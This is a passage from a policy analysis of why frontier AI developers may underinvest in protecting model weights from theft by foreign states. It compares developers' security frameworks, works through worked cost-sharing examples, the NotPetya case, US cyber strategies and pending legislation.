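| The government enforces security standards | High | High | High |
| Only approved developers can sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| The industry certifies its own members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Developers cooperate voluntarily with the government | Low | Low | Low |

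These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues studied regulation in several American industries but found too little public data on firms' security to tell which approach works best.

### What developers promise about state attackers

The published frameworks show which attackers developers plan for. The next table compares the levels of protection that two developers consider appropriate as models become more capable.

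| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's advice for the industry | Google's advice for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources or training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2+ |
| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 | No separate level |
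| Greatly assist cyberattacks | No separate level | No separate level | SL2+ |
| Fully automate AI research | Ambitious research into stronger security | Roughly SL4 | SL4 |

Anthropic first applied ASL-3, a set of protections against misuse and theft, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) did not require ASL-3 security to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the threats it had to stop. Previously, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

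Anthropic said that neither group added much to the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. Its reasoning was that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal it, and that few employees could steal the weights. This may be correct for weapons, but it leaves out the military or economic advantage a state could gain from a stolen model.

Google's SL2+ is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include tests that imitate groups such as state-backed hackers. Google says its actual security may often exceed the recommended level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the new level but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

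OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" security standard without specifying which attackers the standard should stop, and leaves a "Critical" standard for later. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin.

### Promises that depend on rivals

All three companies make some commitments conditional on what other developers do. Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice for the industry in February 2026 because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve safety while others go ahead, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if the company has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic promises to match their protections. It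 says it may also pause in other circumstances, but does not promise to.

Google thinks its recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless all frontier developers adopt them. It may accept weaker security for a model if other companies protect similar models no better. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

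These conditions may be excuses for spending less, but they also reflect a real problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers have equally good models and a state tries to steal both, with a 90 percent chance of success at each. It then has a 99 percent chance of getting at least one. If one developer cuts its risk to 10 percent, that chance falls only to 91 percent. If the other does too, it falls to 19 percent. As in the two-firm game described earlier, protection at one firm is worth more when the other is also secure.

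A clear leader can't use this reasoning to justify weak security. If no other developer has an equally good model, a state can't get one by stealing from a less secure rival, so the leader's security is valuable whatever the others do. Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead applies to this case.

If a state needs to steal only one model, better security at one developer makes the others more likely targets, as with the burglar alarms, and gives them more reason to protect themselves. In ordinary computer networks, however, one firm's security can make other firms safer, so they may free-ride on it.

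The conditional promises are hard to carry out because developers can't easily check one another's security. Anthropic will match its competitors only if it has strong evidence of what they do, and much of that information is secret. Anthropic suggests that outside bodies judge whether each developer's protections are adequate.

### The public record of weight theft

Developers have almost no public cases from which to estimate their risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Intruders had, however, breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by getting into Microsoft's email systems.

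The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Suppose each theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public. If states had stolen weights five times, there would still be a 59 percent chance that the public knew of none. The statement also can't cover thefts in 2026.

Two public accounts from September 2026 concern distillation instead. One is the accusation by American agencies against Chinese AI companies, described earlier. The other is a post listed on OpenAI's *Security* news page about disrupting a distillation campaign. Distillation is easier to detect than weight theft because it leaves traces in the developer's customer records, so public cases probably understate how common weight theft is relative to distillation.

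Firms often raise their security budgets after a major breach, but a developer can't react to a theft it never discovers. Developers have many engineers skilled enough to judge ordinary security products, but a government may know more about how a state would attack. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the US government could share intelligence with developers, test their defences and help vet their staff.

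### Whether competition rewards safety

If customers paid more for safer models, competition could lead developers to spend more on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies this possibility with a model of one AI provider that serves several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. The firms then negotiate their fees, add safety training of their own and compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

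a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost that safety training can reduce, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it. This has the same mathematical form as the first Gordon–Loeb family.

The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors. The provider may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. As an invented example, suppose $10 million of extra training would save the firms $15 million. If the provider can recover only 60 percent of that saving through higher fees, it would earn $9 million, less than the $10 million cost, so it wouldn't fund the training.

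Tsoy considers lower-impact errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Customers save money when an AI model makes fewer errors, so they will pay for some of the improvement. If the $15 million saving went to outsiders instead, the developer couldn't recover any of it through its fees. Tsoy's analysis doesn't cover theft, but the same reasoning suggests that a developer would have even less reason to protect its weights for its customers' sake than to reduce errors.

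The main model also has only one provider, so it can't show how a race between developers affects their security. Mitch and colleagues argue that such a race can lead developers to cut corners, especially if they believe their rivals are not investing in security either. This can do more lasting harm than in ordinary software, because a developer can't take back stolen weights the way a software company can repair a product it released too early.

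In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement increases spending. A strict requirement also lowers profits, which could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

### Which mechanisms carry over

The table applies the general causes of underinvestment to a frontier AI developer facing a state attacker. "Reversed" means the mechanism gives the developer more reason to spend instead of less.

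| Mechanism | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that fall on outsiders | Carries over | A stolen model could harm many people who have no dealings with the developer |
| Weak security at other firms | Carries over | Protecting one model does less good if a state can steal an equally good one elsewhere |
| Free-riding on other firms' security | Reversed | A better-protected rival can make a developer a more likely target |
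| Contracts that leave customers with the loss | Weakened | Many of the victims are not customers, so a better contract would not help them |
| Firms that can't pay for the damage | Weakened | The richest developers could pay for large losses, though not for a catastrophe |
| Managers who escape blame | Carries over | States try to hide their thefts, so managers may never have to answer for them |
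| Missing information about attacks | Carries over | Developers have few public cases to learn from, and some thefts may stay hidden |
| Security products that buyers can't judge | Weakened | Developers have expert staff, although they can't easily test a product against a top state operation |
| Pressure to release first and repair later | Carries over | Security slows research, and the developer would bear only part of the harm from a theft |

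## Who should pay for defence against foreign states

In an earlier example with invented numbers, a developer turned down a $2 billion programme that would have made a state 15 percentage points less likely to steal its model weights. The programme would have reduced expected losses by $1.5 billion for the developer and $4.5 billion for outsiders. A government could pay for the programme or order the developer to pay. Many people who argue about that choice treat it as the single question of whether defence against foreign states is a job for governments or companies.

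### Four questions in one

Who pays for security is a separate question from who does the work, who decides how much protection is enough, and who is held responsible for a theft. For example, a developer could build a secure data centre to an intelligence agency's standard, get half the money from taxpayers, and still owe damages if a thief got in.

The next table shows three ways to pay for the $2 billion programme. Taxpayers count as outsiders.

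| Arrangement | Developer pays | Taxpayers pay | Developer's net gain | Outsiders' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays for everything | $0 | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Government pays just enough to persuade the developer | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 | $4.0 billion |
| Government orders the developer to pay | $2.0 billion | $0 | −$0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

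The combined gain is $4 billion in every row. Who pays affects only how the developer and outsiders share that gain, as long as the payment doesn't change how the developer behaves.

### The argument for public responsibility

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. National defence is the usual example. An army that deters an invasion also protects people who paid nothing for it, so a private company would struggle to sell that protection.

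Protecting model weights is partly a public good. If a hostile army fails to obtain a model, the whole country is safer, but the developer can't charge everyone who benefits. The developer also protects its own sales, so it has reason to pay for some of the protection.

In the law review article *Regulating Cyber-Security*, Nathan Sales (2013) argues that companies running critical infrastructure underinvest in defence because of externalities, free-riding and public-goods problems. He compares this underinvestment to problems in environmental law, product liability and public health. The comparison supports government action more than government payment, since environmental law often makes polluters pay for cleaner equipment.

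Governments also have powers that companies lack. A company can't impose sanctions, and it usually commits a crime if it breaks into its attacker's computers. The specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the most important of their proposals. Such a strategy could protect every developer at once, although a government can't punish a theft it never discovers.

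Governments also hold intelligence that companies can't gather. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* focuses mainly on models that developers use internally before releasing them, and warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about these models than American officials do.

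Without such intelligence, public warnings are hard to judge. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated a 90 percent chance that Chinese spies already work at the two companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the accusation irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, a Romanian news report. A counterintelligence service is better placed than a developer to find out who is right.

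### The argument for private responsibility

The developer runs the systems that a spy would attack. It decides how many copies of the weights exist, which employees can access them and whether to train a more dangerous model. It also keeps the profits. If taxpayers pay for protection, the developer has less reason to consider that cost when making these decisions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn its developer $1.5 billion but need $2 billion of protection. The developer won't build the model if it has to pay for the protection, but will if taxpayers pay. Building it would then leave society worse off unless the model is worth at least another $0.5 billion to other people.

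The problem is worse if the government covers the losses from a theft instead of the cost of preventing one. In the $2 billion example, if the government promised to repay 80 percent of the developer's own losses, the programme would be worth only $0.3 billion to the developer, down from $1.5 billion. The government would then have to contribute $1.7 billion instead of $0.5 billion to persuade the developer to go ahead with it.

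The richest developers can also afford to protect themselves, as Anthropic's cash reserves show. An order to pay would therefore not ruin them, but they may still refuse to pay voluntarily for a programme that costs them more than it saves.

Governments and companies can also leave the job to each other. In *Public–Private Partnerships in National Cyber-Security Strategies*, Madeline Carr (2016) found that the American and British governments regarded privately owned infrastructure as vital to national security but were reluctant to claim authority over protecting it, while companies were reluctant to accept responsibility or liability for national security. In *Public-Private Cybersecurity*, Kristen Eichensehr (2017) describes American companies that already do work resembling a government's, such as identifying the states behind attacks. She worries that companies are hard to hold to the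 standards of accountability that the public expects of officials.

### What happened after NotPetya

The 2017 NotPetya attack is a useful test because Russian military intelligence carried it out, but it spread through networks run by companies such as Merck and Maersk. Microsoft had released a patch for the main software flaw three months earlier, and only the companies could install it on their machines. The patch was not a complete defence, because the program also used passwords it found on infected computers to reach patched ones.

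Governments could do little for the victims afterwards. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia in 2018, and American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020, but neither step compensated anyone. Merck's insurers refused its claim, arguing that its policies excluded acts of war. Merck had to sue, and courts in New Jersey ruled in its favour. The companies' customers had no such policy to claim on, though Crosignani and colleagues estimate that they lost even more.

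The NotPetya case supports making governments responsible for deterrence and firms responsible for prevention. Merck could not punish Russia, and no government agency could have reorganised Maersk's network from outside. The case also shows the need to settle in advance who pays for the damage from a state's attack.

NotPetya is a poor guide to how much AI developers would spend on security unprompted. Companies have a strong reason to prevent attacks like it, because they can't work without their data. A developer whose weights are copied can still operate the next day, so it has less reason to prevent the theft.

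### Two American strategies

American policy on who should be responsible for cybersecurity changed between 2023 and 2026. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed shifting responsibility from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations "most capable and best-positioned" to reduce the risk for everyone. This is close to the least-cost avoider idea. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison, *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), the 2023 strategy also called for more regulation, liability for sellers of insecure software and compulsory standards for critical infrastructure.

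The White House published its current strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), on March 6. Davis Wright Tremaine finds no discussion in it of new regulations or greater liability for American companies. The strategy concentrates on confronting foreign attackers and simplifying existing rules, and promises companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), all six parts of the strategy resemble earlier policies. The strategy therefore changes how the government tries to influence companies more than it changes what the government wants to protect.

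Both strategies leave most of the cost with a frontier AI developer. Under the 2023 principle, a rich and technically skilled company should pay because it is well placed to reduce the risk. Under the 2026 strategy, the developer pays for whatever protection it chooses, so in the example it would still turn down the $2 billion programme. Tougher action against foreign attackers could reduce the need for the programme if it made the consequences of a theft worse for them.

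Paying companies to disrupt foreign networks would also give them part of a job that, under the argument for public responsibility, belongs to states. If a company disabled the wrong network abroad, its government might have to deal with the consequences.

### Proposals for AI developers

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues for much heavier government involvement. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of the most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres and staff with federal security clearances. The government would classify the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Arnold calls the spending a "strategic co-investment" by the government that would strengthen the leading developers financially. He doesn't say what share taxpayers should pay, although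 the table above shows that who gains depends heavily on whether they pay in full or contribute a small amount.

Arnold thinks that asking companies to defend themselves against a determined state will fail. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that the United States can't safeguard its model weights if China decides to steal them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' account, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*. RAND was more hopeful about stopping ordinary state operations. If RAND is right, some models may need less than Arnold proposes.

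The clearances could be the most damaging part of Arnold's plan. Antena 3 cites an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that researchers from China make up 38 percent of the top AI specialists working in the United States, slightly more than Americans do. Excluding most of them would reduce the risk from insiders but also slow the research the plan is meant to protect.

The Frontier Model Forum prefers smaller changes. In the June 2026 testimony described earlier, Meserole declined to advocate specific policies but recommended strengthening existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. The Forum's members have agreed to tell one another about threats and vulnerabilities, and many developers also share information with the government voluntarily. Meserole wants clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public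 could obtain information a company gives to an agency.

The Cipher Brief article proposes new institutions, including an information-sharing centre for AI and a lead federal agency to support the industry. Meserole argues that using existing relationships would be quicker. That is plausible, but voluntary channels also suit the Forum's members, on whom they impose no security standard. Neither proposal would give a developer a reason to act on a warning if others would bear most of the loss.

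The White House has also favoured voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Antena 3 reports that Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor could tell a board that the company's security is weak, but the company could legally ignore the advice. The companies also pay for their own controls, so the accord does not make an unprofitable security programme worth buying.

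Senators Grassley and Banks have pressed nine AI companies in letters to explain how they detect Chinese espionage, manage insiders and alert the government to threats, according to Traders Union's *Senate Judiciary leaders press AI companies to tighten safeguards against Chinese espionage*. Frank answers would help Congress judge the size of the problem, but the letters can't make a company spend more on security.

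### What Congress has passed

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which Arnold supports, would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a "playbook" for defending AI technologies. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill authorises no new money and no regulation. Representative Darin LaHood introduced the bill on June 11, 2025, and the House sent it to the Intelligence Committee that day. The tracking page for the bill, wtfvote.us' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, shows no progress since then.

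Congress nevertheless enacted much of the idea in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) directs the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the parts of its supply chain that would help an adversary most. The NSA may work with companies that volunteer, and may provide computing resources. The section doesn't require developers to follow the guidance.

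Another section of the same law uses the government's power as a customer. Kraus (2026) explains in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that Section 1513 orders cyber and physical security standards for the AI systems the Defense Department adopts, and makes meeting them a condition of the relevant contracts. This resembles the approved-supplier approach in Mitch and colleagues' comparison. But the standards are meant to reduce risks to the department, so they may not cover the weights of models it doesn't use.

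Several newer proposals are before Congress:

- A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would write voluntary security standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.
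- The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on October 22, 2026, would have the government's standards institute develop voluntary standards against distillation attacks, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports.
- The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to let the NSA examine powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
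- The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* notes that nobody would face liability because of its findings.

The American AI Security Act is the most demanding of these, but its reviews are for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons. A model can be stolen months before it is ready for release, so a review at the time of release would come too late to prevent many thefts. The penalties in the Great American AI Act also look small next to a leading developer's revenue. At $1 million a day, a year of penalties would equal less than two days of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

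### Matching each remedy to a failure

The four main remedies correct different causes of underinvestment. The last two columns give rough judgements.

| Remedy | Problem it corrects | Problem that remains | Cost in independence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research | Each developer waits for others to pay for tools that all could use | Developers may not install the tools | Low | Results take years, but no model has to wait |
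| Shared intelligence | Developers know too little about state attackers | Developers still ignore outsiders' losses | Low to moderate | Quick where channels already exist |
| Subsidy | A programme is worth its cost to society but not to the developer | The developer may take more risks | Depends on the conditions | Slow if Congress must approve the money |
| Mandate | Developers ignore outsiders' losses, or fear falling behind if they act alone | Officials may require the wrong measures | High | Can delay every developer |

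Shared research suits tools that the whole industry could use. *AI Security Priorities* lists a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights among its ten most important areas. If one developer paid to design it, the others could benefit without paying. Spending on shared research has been modest. Meserole says the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations since it began. The $100 million a year in the draft bill would have to cover all of the federal centre's work, and it is about what Anthropic spent on computing every two days in the first half of 2026.

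Intelligence helps a developer that misjudges the threat, but a warning may not be enough for one that understands the threat and would bear little of the loss. A House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese AI models (2026) describes a similar case. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, while much of the risk fell on the country. Congress later had to spend billions of taxpayer dollars to remove it.

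A subsidy can correct that problem, but the government needs to know how much to offer. In the $2 billion example, $0.5 billion is enough because the developer would lose $10 billion in a theft. If the developer claimed it would lose only $4 billion, the programme would appear to save it $0.6 billion, and it could ask for $1.4 billion. Officials would struggle to disprove the claim, since nobody has reliable figures for these losses. They could also pay for protection the developer already planned to buy.

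A mandate doesn't require the government to know the developer's private loss. It can also solve the problem described earlier, in which two competing developers would both gain from a six-week delay but neither would delay alone. But officials must know which measures work, and a slow approval process is expensive. The American AI Security Act allows 30 days for a review, with a possible 30-day extension. For a model that would earn $10 billion a year, a 60-day delay would cost about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as the security programme. The cost would be lower if the NSA did its review while the developer was still running its own tests.

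Refusing public money doesn't guarantee a developer's independence. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, as Lau and colleagues describe. Lawmakers from both parties questioned their legal basis. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. A developer may therefore prefer a clear security mandate to voluntary arrangements, if the mandate also limits what officials can demand without warning.
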